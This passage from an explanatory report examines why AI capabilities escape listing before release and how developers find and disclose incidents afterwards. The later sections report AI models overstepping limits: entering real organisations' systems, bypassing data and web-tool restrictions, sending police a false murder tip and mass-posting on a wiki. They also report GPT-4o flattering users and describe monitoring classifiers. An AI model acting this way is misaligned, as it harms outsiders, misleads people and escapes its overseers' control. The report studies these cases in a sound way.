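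Desai and colleagues also asked Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, writing two comments as each user from only a username and the name of a community. For 74 of the 166 users it knew well and had recognised from real comments, the model later attributed at least one of its own imitations to the person it was imitating. Human readers might not be fooled, but the result suggests that a model able to unmask someone may also be able to impersonate them. The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing. Anyone who keeps records on the assumption that unsigned text is anonymous has reason to review them.

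### Historical ciphers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within about two weeks, people using it and other general-purpose models had begun to solve previously unsolved historical ciphers. The engineer Carter Church used Astra to decipher a Napoleonic letter from 1809. The Straits Times reported in October that Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had solved most of those on the list since mid-September.

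This is stronger evidence than a collection of lucky guesses. Tomokiyo wrote his list before anyone knew which ciphers a model would solve, so it also includes the ones the models failed to solve. No solutions existed for the models to memorise. The solution to a long cipher can also be checked by reading it, because a wrong key will almost never turn several pages of symbols into sensible French. Solutions to very short ciphers are less certain, since more than one key may produce readable text.

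Nobody seems to have measured how much the models contributed compared with the people who chose the ciphers, prepared clean copies and rejected bad solutions. An ordinary user who pastes in a photograph of an old letter may do much worse than Church.

### Old abilities and new models

Some of these abilities already existed in models that people were using, while others seem to have first appeared in a newer one. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by giving the older model the same task, with the best prompt anyone has found since.

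GPT-4o's chess clearly passes this test, because better prompts brought out a skill people thought it lacked, with no change to the model. This also casts doubt on the idea that chess skill first appeared in GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-4 had also learned from good games, and its illegal moves against Carlini may have come more from the chat format he had to use than from a lack of skill. Step-by-step reasoning was also at least partly present before people knew how to elicit it.

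The basic skill of locating photos predates o3, since OpenAI's 2023 model could often name a city and GPT-4o could often match o3, but o3 probably improved its precision. There is little evidence that author identification arrived suddenly. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to identify who wrote Piper's film review a week before Opus 4.7 succeeded, but that is only one text. Desai and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which models could already identify famous authors but struggled with less popular ones, which suggests that the skill had been growing for some time. The timing suggests that solving the ciphers depended on the new models of September 2026, but an older model might have solved some of the easier ones if anybody had tried.

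Desai and colleagues did this comparison properly for a related skill, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text and whether a person or an AI came up with its ideas. They tested 72 models from the previous two years on the same 860 documents. GPT-4o got both answers right 27% of the time, GPT-5.2, from 2025, did so 59% of the time, and the best models of late 2026 did so more than 90% of the time. Scores rose closely with the models' general ability. In May 2026, people had mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. Researchers had good evidence that older models were bad at this, but it was out of date within months.

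How long users took to find an ability depended less on how remarkable it was than on whether people were already trying the task. Piper had her drafts ready, chess players had been testing language models for fun, and anyone with a new tool could try it on Tomokiyo's list. In each case the first success came within days or a couple of weeks. Step-by-step reasoning and GPT-4o's chess ability took months or longer to find because someone first had to think of a different way to prompt the model.

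These delays are probably shorter than is typical, because they include only abilities that someone has found, and mostly ones surprising enough to become famous. An ability that has gone unnoticed since 2023 already has a delay of three years, but it cannot be counted until someone discovers it.

### How far the stories exaggerate

User reports may give a skewed picture of what a model can do, because people tend to post their successes. Suppose 1,000 people each give a model one photo, and it finds the exact location of 5% of the photos. Fifty people then have an astonishing result to post, while the other 950 have little reason to post anything.

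In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave o3 six pictures, flipped left to right and stripped of hidden location data. It located a heap of rocks in the Himalayas to within a few kilometres, and it was about 110 miles out on an almost featureless plain in the American Southwest. It got a student's room, a patch of grass and his old house wrong, and the correct river was only its fourth guess for a close-up of brown water. Alexander deserves credit for publishing the misses too, because the rocks alone would give readers too high an opinion of o3.

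The second part of the objection is that some of these feats are less superhuman than they look. Willison (2025), in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, describes a contest between o3 and Sam Patterson, an expert at GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where street photos were taken. o3 won narrowly on points over five rounds, although Patterson's guess was closer in three of them. Alexander replied that the pictures were too easy and that Patterson had not used Piper's special prompt. Goedecke's later test largely undermines the second reply. Five rounds are too few to show who is better, but they suggest that o3 was near the top of the human range and not far beyond it.

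A model's ability to identify authors looks different when compared with people's. Gloire and Mitra, in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), had humans and a model try to identify who wrote anonymised papers under the same conditions. The model narrowed each paper to about two candidates on average and included the true author 61.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as the humans did. Here the sceptics underestimated the ability, or at least how soon later models would have it.

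The stories are least reliable about how the models identify authors. Claude's explanation to Piper was that people in the effective altruism movement famously love the film she had reviewed, which she thinks is untrue. Desai and colleagues had an AI system check the factual claims in such explanations against web searches, and it found most of them correct. But even a true claim about an author may not be why the model chose that name.

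First reports have therefore been good evidence that an ability exists when someone else could repeat the result, but poor evidence of how often it works or which prompt is responsible. Goedecke needed only an afternoon to cast doubt on the famous prompt for o3, but did so a year late.

### The cases compared

The table gives the dates, and what the developer had published about each ability before users found it.

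| Ability and model | Released | Found | In the maker's documents? | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3 | June 2020 | Widely known from early 2022, about 1½ years later | No | Models solved whole categories of mathematics problems they had failed |
| Chess, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 18 September 2023 | By users, within 4 days | Not in OpenAI's short description | About half as good after implausible moves |
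| Chess, GPT-4o | May 2024 | By Dynomight, about 6 months later | Unclear | Nearly matched the older model with better prompts |
| Locating photos, o3 | 16 April 2025 | By users, within 1 day | In GPT-4V's card (2023), not in o3's | Median error of 83 km on 200 images |
| Naming authors, Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | By Piper, within 1 day | Unclear | Opus 4.7 not measured; Fable 5.2 named the author of 55.5% of 15,136 reviews |
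| Historical ciphers, GPT-6 Astra and others | 3 September 2026 (Astra) | By users, within about 2 weeks | Unclear | Most of one list of unsolved ciphers solved by October |

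## Which capabilities resist listing, and why

OpenAI could easily have listed o3's skill at locating photographs, because it had already tested an earlier model for it. Other capabilities are hard to list even for an honest developer with a good test team, for six common reasons that each need a different remedy. Several reasons can apply to the same capability. For example, few testers would have thought to ask Claude who wrote an unpublished column, and fewer still could have checked the answer.

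### No one thought to ask

A tester can record a capability only if somebody has proposed a task that requires it, and there are too many possible tasks to propose them all. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) built their *Skill-Mix* test around this fact. They listed 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing. For each task, a few skills and a topic are picked at random, and the model must write a short passage that uses them all. With four skills at a time, the lists allow about 408 million different tasks.

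A wider range of tasks soon becomes impossible to cover. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, 1,000 subjects and 20 formats, such as a letter, a table or a photograph. Tasks that combine two skills with one subject and one format number

499,500 × 1,000 × 20 ≈ 10 billion

because 1,000 skills make 499,500 pairs. At ten cents each, roughly what Lu, Hu and Clune paid for automatically generated tasks, testing them all once would cost $1 billion. With three skills there are 3.3 trillion tasks, and the bill comes to more than $330 billion. A set of a million tests would cover one in 10,000 of the two-skill tasks and about one in 3.3 million of the three-skill tasks.

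These figures overstate the problem, because most combinations don't need a separate test. Yu and colleagues needed only a few hundred runs to estimate how often a model succeeds at a random combination. GPT-4 did reasonably well at combining five skills, while most of the other models couldn't handle three. But an average is little help in finding the rare combination at which a model is unexpectedly good, and sampling from a list can't test a skill that isn't on it.

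Knowing the training data would not fully solve this either. Yu and colleagues estimate that at least a third of the answers in which GPT-4 successfully combined five skills used a mix of skills and topic that did not appear in its training text.

A company can also miss a capability because it is thinking about its own product. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had trained GPT-3 further for role-playing. Players discovered that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any topic, which gave them general access to GPT-3.

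Once somebody asks whether a model has a capability, listing it usually takes little work. Developers can therefore reduce surprises by collecting questions from more kinds of people, from past conversations and from several models.

### Only an outsider can check the answer

A test needs questions and correct answers, and sometimes only people outside the company, such as the author of an unpublished text, have the answers. Another example comes from Ganguli and colleagues, who asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. They think nobody should use language models for this, and chose the task to illustrate how a harmful ability can develop unnoticed as models grow.

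The experiment was possible because the news organisation ProPublica had compiled data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, including whether each person reoffended. A tester without those outcomes could have collected thousands of confident predictions and still not known whether they were accurate.

When the answers needed to test a capability are confidential, a developer can work with whoever holds them. Desai and colleagues were able to test author identification on confidential peer reviews because one of them had helped run the conference. A hospital or court could similarly run a developer's test on its own records and return only the score. Arranging this takes time and trust, but it doesn't require any scientific advance.

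Testing before release doesn't work for long-range predictions, because nobody has the answers yet. To check whether a model can tell which of today's defendants will reoffend within ten years, a tester would have to wait ten years. The tester could try the model on old cases instead, but it may have read about those in training.

### The capability depends on something added later

Lin points out that the same base model can support very different systems, depending on the tools and software around it. Someone other than the developer may build these, and some may not exist when the model is released.

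Even a new way of prompting can make an old test misleading. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that asking for step-by-step reasoning beat ordinary prompting on mathematics problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. Someone who had tried the method on a small model would reasonably have given up on it. Similarly, further training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design.

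Further training can greatly change what a model can do without another expensive main training run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that further training often draws out latent capabilities, so models that cost about the same to train can perform very differently.

What a model can do can also depend on the other AI agents it interacts with. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys research in which groups of agents spontaneously developed shared conventions. A tester who examined one agent at a time would not see this.

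Lin's advice to describe a capability together with its set-up works for tools that already exist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends assessing the whole configured system, because developers may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions the system has in use. But developers cannot test a system with tools that have not been invented yet.

### The task was known but the level jumped

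A developer may test a skill many times, find it poor, and then train a model that is suddenly good at it. Ganguli and colleagues, most of them then at Anthropic, explained in 2022 why this can happen even though AI progress looks smooth overall.

Developers train a language model to predict text and measure its average error with a number called the loss. The loss falls predictably as they add computation, data and parameters, so a company can estimate its next model's general ability before paying to train it. But any one skill accounts for a tiny part of the text a model predicts, so the skill can change abruptly while the loss hardly changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than the conditions on a particular day.

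Some capabilities improve abruptly as models get larger, and adding three-digit numbers is a clear example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. DeepMind's model Gopher showed a similar jump on a broad multiple-choice exam. Its versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing would give 25%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

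#### Sudden jumps, or an effect of the scoring?

Wei and colleagues collected many more cases and called them emergent abilities, a name that stuck. By their definition, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Berti and colleagues report that Wei's list contains 137 abilities.

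The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it was given a single example. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same general design and about eight times as much computation. Anyone who had listed the task as something such models couldn't do, and blamed their design, would have been wrong about the next generation.

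Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the tokens are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ

whereas the expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises. The table shows both for an answer of five tokens.

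| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

When a test gives no partial credit, a steadily improving model scores near zero and then appears to leap. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting the tokens that needed correcting, it improved gradually with model size. They also gave the small models many more problems and found that their accuracy was low but not zero. They produced "emergent" abilities in simple image models just by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

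#### What later research found

Partial credit also has problems. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 may need only one token corrected, but it is wrong by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling test, this kind of score barely separated easy questions from hard ones and didn't closely track how many answers were exactly right. Users usually need the exact answer. CSET makes a similar point, and adds that researchers devised the smoother scores only after seeing the jumps.

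Some jumps remain even with smoother scoring. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Du and colleagues scored three models by how much probability they gave to the correct option and still found sudden improvements. Sun and Wang found no sharp transitions in the scores of thousands of models on twelve well-known tests, but averaging over so many differently trained models could easily hide a jump in any one family.

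Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation for much of the disagreement. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. The seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They then tested the models on longer numbers than any in their training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had failed. The share of successes rose gradually as the models grew. But a researcher who trains only one model at each size may get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and see a sudden jump.

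The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score. They saw the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting its last layers in 80 ways and retraining it partly on multiple-choice questions. These models are small because nobody can afford to train a leading one 80 times, so a developer that trains its best model once can't find out whether it got lucky.

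Forecasting has improved as well. CSET describes a 2021 forecasting competition in which researchers badly underestimated how well models would do on certain tasks a year later, although their next forecasts were much better. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackled the problem that small models score close to zero on hard tests and so show no trend. They gave the models hints, for example by showing them part of a worked solution, and measured how accuracy rose as the hints grew. A bigger hint has much the same effect as a bigger model. They could therefore fit one curve to both, with roughly this shape:

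accuracy = σ(*aC* + *bH* + *c*)

*C* is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, *H* is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The version they used also lets the curve start above 0 and level off below 1. To forecast a large model's score on the original test, they entered its *C* and set *H* to zero.

One such curve predicted a large model's score of 25.9% on school mathematics problems to within 3 points, based only on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. An ordinary forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. Across three tests and several model families, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

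Both sides of the dispute were partly right. The scoring explains many of the famous jumps and chance probably explains some others, but some skills do arrive abruptly in a particular model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly concludes that careful scoring reduces the irregularity without removing it. The drawback of the better forecasts for anyone making a list is that they need a named test, and the hints have to come from worked solutions or a stronger model. A developer could use these forecasts to learn that its next model will be much better at a task it already measures, but not to find new tasks. The surest way to catch a jump is to test the finished model again, including on everything that earlier models failed.

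### Ordinary prompts do not reach it

A model can develop a capability during training before normal prompting can elicit it. Researchers made the password-locked models described earlier hide their capabilities in this way. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, saw the same thing happen without any deliberate hiding.

They trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. Then they asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. To succeed, a model had to treat size and colour as separate things and combine them in a new way. The researchers saved copies during training and tried each copy in three ways:

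- They entered the normal description of a small blue circle.
- They exaggerated the colour in the description, asking for a stronger blue than any in the training pictures.
- They changed the numbers inside the model that represented size and colour.

With the normal description, some of the five training runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps (a step is one update of the model's parameters), but the others never did. With either of the other methods, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps. None of the three methods worked before then, so the later success of the exaggerated colour is good evidence that it was drawing out a skill the model already had.

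Vague training descriptions widened the gap. In another experiment, the researchers hid the colour word in half of the descriptions of red triangles, then asked the model for blue triangles. Exaggerating the colour worked after about 1,000 training steps, but with the normal description three of the five runs still failed after 2,000.

The team also used photographs of celebrities' faces to test whether a model could produce women wearing hats, a combination missing from its training. When given a normal description, the model failed throughout 2 million training steps. When the researchers changed the numbers inside the model, it succeeded from about 500,000 steps. Anyone testing it only with normal descriptions would have concluded for the remaining 1.5 million steps that it lacked the skill.

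Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general may have hidden capabilities of this kind, but their evidence for large language models is weak. Most of the pictures were 32 pixels wide and showed a single shape, and the researchers acknowledge that real concepts are far more complicated. The "normal description" was also one fixed set of numbers, whereas people can ask a chatbot for the same thing in thousands of ways, one of which may well work. The researchers also knew exactly which missing picture to look for.

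There is a partial parallel in language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied small models from the Pythia family at many points in training. Several simple skills appeared abruptly when the model learned which earlier words to use in predicting the next one. The researchers copied those attention patterns from a version that had just gained a skill into the version saved before it, which then showed most of the skill. This shows that the older version was close to having the skill, but it is weaker evidence that the skill was already present, because the copied patterns may have been the missing part.

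The elicitation methods described earlier can help a tester find a hidden capability only if the tester already has some idea what to look for.

### The list came from an older version

A new model can lose abilities as well as gain them. OpenAI's newer models, for example, were less accurate than o3 at identifying where photographs were taken. If developers save work by copying the last model's list and adding what is new, the list may include abilities the new model has lost and leave out some it has gained.

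Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study of how performance changes as models get better at predicting text. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell, rose before falling, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small changes to the experiment could also change the result. On one test of common sense, scores rose and then fell in one study but improved steadily in another. The models were fairly small research models, so these results don't measure how often commercial models lose skills, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model that improves overall will improve at every task.

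Chance also makes some capabilities hard to list. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten copies of each Pythia model that differed only in their random seed. Some copies of the smallest models never learned to repeat a simple sequence, but all ten copies learned to at the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. Retraining a model with only the seed changed could therefore add or remove a skill, at least when the skill is near the limit of what a model of that size can learn. Fine-tuning can also damage existing skills, so Lin advises developers to check afterwards for anything that has got worse.

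*Small-Scale Experiments* gives some grounds for reusing one model's list of capabilities for another. It describes evidence that models which predict text equally well tend to have the same capabilities, even ones that are hard to know in advance. But Berti and colleagues cite two models that predicted text equally well and still differed dramatically in what they could do. Developers also release a new model because it is better than the old one, so the two will seldom predict text equally well.

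A developer can fix this by putting a version and date on each entry and rerunning the old tests, both those the last model passed and those it failed. Some of these tests are very cheap, such as Goedecke's $15 comparison of photographs.

### What time and money can fix

Some of these problems would disappear if developers spent more on testing. Others would remain however much they spent.

| Why the capability is missing | Could a well-funded developer list it before release? |
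|---|---|
| No one thought to ask | Yes for any particular question, but not for every question |
| Only an outsider can check the answer | Usually, if the outsider helps; not if the answer lies in the future |
| It depends on something added later | Yes for tools that exist, no for tools that nobody has built |
| The level jumped | Yes, by testing the finished model |
| Ordinary prompts do not reach it | Often, if somebody suspects that it is there |
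| The list came from an older version | Yes, by repeating the old tests |

Some capabilities can't be listed before release because testing them would require tools that don't exist yet or answers that nobody knows. Others could be tested but are missed because nobody asks the right question. A tester with unlimited time could in theory try every prompt of a given length, since the number is finite, but in practice nobody can tell when a list of worthwhile questions is complete.

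Automated searches can easily mislead a tester about whether a list of capabilities is complete. When Lu and colleagues repeated their search with different random seeds, they found a consistent collection of tasks each time. But the same model generated the questions in every run, and using a different one revealed many more kinds of task. Statistical guarantees have the limits described earlier. Even *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which sets out to certify when a system is safe to release, assumes predefined categories of failure and a fixed pattern of use.

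*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a dangerous capability exists. It describes the capabilities that nobody has assessed as a conceptual remainder that no one could count. A developer can admit that its list is incomplete and still have good grounds for releasing a model, particularly if it can withdraw the model later.

### Are dangerous capabilities easier to list?

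Supporters of short lists can accept all this and reply that dangerous capabilities are the exception, because so many people are looking for them. This reply has considerable merit. Companies already test for hacking and for help with biological weapons, which removes the most stubborn obstacle in those areas, that nobody thinks to ask about a capability, and gives testers a reason to look for hidden ones. The best example is Anthropic's discovery of how well Mythos Preview could hack.

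But dangerous capabilities may be among the easiest to list and yet the hardest to measure accurately. CSET describes an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. Groups with and without a model spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans. The results suggested that the models did not help, but they came almost a year after GPT-4's release. By contrast, anyone can test a model's chess in an afternoon. CSET also doubts that it would be easy to find a smooth measure for forecasting when a later model would start to help.

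The claim is also partly circular, because if "dangerous" means what safety teams already worry about, they will naturally look for it. A fairer test is whether developers had looked for abilities that later turned out to be worrying. The ability to work out where a photograph was taken supports the claim, because OpenAI tested for it in 2023, partly out of concern for privacy. Author identification seems to count against it, though Anthropic may have known more than it published. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that developers look for the harms people have already imagined.

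Attackers can also uncover capabilities the developer missed by adding tools the developer never tried, training an open-weight model further, or combining skills that look harmless individually. A developer that has tested thoroughly for weapons and hacking capabilities may therefore still miss an unfamiliar route to either.

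## Whether discovery after release comes soon enough

Users found within a day that o3 could locate photographs, but a quick discovery protects nobody unless someone who can act on it hears about it in time. Suppose people use a newly found ability to harm others at a steady rate of *h* victims a day. The number harmed before the developer fixes the problem is then

victims = *h* × (days to notice + days to report + days to act)

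so one slow step can waste all the time saved in the others. For a single catastrophic attack, what matters is whether the whole delay is shorter than the time an attacker needs to prepare.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

The evidence with the clearest dates for when a developer noticed unintended behavior comes from Anthropic, which spent part of 2026 searching its records for such behavior by Claude. Most of what it found concerns propensities more than capabilities, and occurred in tests and internal work rather than in customers' use. Anthropic had the transcripts, so the behavior should have been easier to notice than it would be after a release.

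The search started with hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. On 30 July the company reported three cases in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet.

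The scan missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August only because they were assembling files to share with METR. The transcripts included a fourth break-in, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

That discovery prompted a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those, because a person reading one a minute would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious.

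This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of the search. A method that missed half of all such break-ins would still find all four about 6% of the time. The reviewer was itself a Claude model, so it may overlook the same things as the Claude models it judged.

#### The false tip

On 18 July, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The test had it make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude's instructions prohibited several kinds of action, including submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

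Anthropic's Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip, which went to spam and never reached an investigator. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report gives 8 October as the date it told them. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

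By the police's dates, 81 days passed between the tip and the warning, and for the first 72 Anthropic did not know about the tip. Calling the police as soon as it found out would have saved only nine days. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. People who receive a false statement from an AI model may have no way of knowing where it came from, so a developer can't count on them to report the problem.

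Anthropic found the tip almost three weeks after publishing the results of its wide search. That search was for cases as serious as a break-in, and a form sent through a public web page doesn't look like one. Searching records afterwards therefore has some of the same weakness as testing beforehand, because somebody still has to decide what to look for.

#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) made the tip public along with other cases. In some of these, Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or had bypassed restrictions on data or on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, all of which Anthropic notified. The company described the real-world impact as minimal.

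Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. It attributed the false tip instead to Claude producing example content for its task.

Anthropic shut down the testing process that had produced the tip and added a validation step to later tests. It is also changing how it trains Claude and has built tools to block such actions. Bot Mutiny reports that these tools blocked every case in the report when Anthropic tried them, but that is weaker evidence that they would block cases nobody has seen yet.

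Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person in real time, which would cut the delay in noticing from months to seconds. But it probably wouldn't have blocked Haiku's tip, because Haiku was supposed to have internet access when it sent the tip.

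Anthropic's most drastic step was to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders from actions nobody has thought of, as well as known ones. A developer can't do the same for its customers, many of whom want an AI agent because it can use the internet.

### Telling people outside the company

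A developer may notice a problem and not disclose it. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had made on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

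The framework followed later that month. Under it, OpenAI publicly reports misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, before fully explaining it. Fortune reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September.

Publishing before the explanation is ready makes sense because explanations take time. Another developer can search its own records as soon as it knows roughly what happened, and a website owner can check for strange posts without knowing what in the model's training caused them. But first accounts are often wrong. Anthropic warned that its view of the October cases might change with further analysis, and readers may remember the first version.

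Early reports can also help attackers if they describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations and many details for this reason and because the organisations asked it to. That seems a reasonable compromise, although it makes the report harder for outsiders to check.

The larger weakness is that OpenAI wrote the framework itself and decides which cases fall under it. A company has reason to interpret such a rule narrowly, because disclosing a case may make it look worse than competitors that stay silent, and it may end up in court. ABC News reports that an intrusion by OpenAI agents into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, led to a lawsuit.

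Google's record suggests that disclosure can take months without a firm rule. In a security test in May, its Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached the company, and the story came out in September. Google says the model stopped each time.

Conrad Stosz, who works at the AI oversight organisation Transluce and used to head the US government's centre for AI standards, called it encouraging that Anthropic had come forward voluntarily. But Stosz thought the case showed the need for credible outside checks. The evidence supports that need fairly well, since METR's request for files led to the discovery of the fourth break-in and outside researchers exposed the posts on the wiki.

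### When the law requires a report

In September 2026, leaders of American technology companies signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", but EU and state laws determine when companies have to report something.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days | Has applied since August 2025 |
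| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for the most widespread cases | Little practical effect until the delayed high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Has applied since January 2026 |
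| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

All four duties depend on what counts as an incident. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system's failure leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
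- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's definition is narrower. It covers stolen or altered model weights, or a loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

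The remaining trigger requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further. It would have required reports of some events that had hurt nobody, including a model acting on its own in a way that provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, though with a shorter deadline.

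#### An ability that has hurt no one

Kelsey Piper's discovery that Claude could recognise her prose would not have triggered any of these duties. It caused no deaths or damage, and Claude identified only Piper, at her own request. If an employer later used the same ability to identify a whistleblower and then dismissed them, that might breach EU laws protecting fundamental rights and so count as a serious incident. But the whistleblower would already have lost their job, and Anthropic could report the incident only after learning what the employer had done.

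The false tip hurt no one either, and it did not deceive Anthropic. Even a model that proved far better at hacking than its developer had believed would not have caused a critical safety incident in California for that reason alone.

European regulators may still learn of a discovery like that in another way. A company that has signed the Code of Practice must update the safety report it gave the AI Office if it has good grounds to think that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Those grounds can include a material change in the model's capabilities or a near miss. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Both kinds of report go to regulators, not the public, and cover only the gravest risks, so author identification would probably not qualify for either.

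Legislators had a sensible reason to wait for harm. Users discover new model capabilities every day, and an agency that received a report of each one would soon have the same problem as the data-protection authorities that once collected notices from everybody. Aviation has a middle way, in which American pilots can report near misses confidentially to a programme run by NASA, which gives them some protection against penalties for unintentional violations. A similar programme for AI could collect reports only of discoveries that came close to causing serious harm.

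Reporting deadlines also don't make companies notice incidents sooner, because they generally run from when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the false tip, which was 81 days after the event. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, Anthropic would still have met it.

### Withdrawing a model

OpenAI's quickest well-known correction came in April 2025. On Thursday the 24th, it began releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or upset. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognized the problem from complaints and its own monitoring. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

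OpenAI's tests before release had not detected the update's sycophancy. The company had no test for it at that stage, and small trials suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and public use confirmed the problem.

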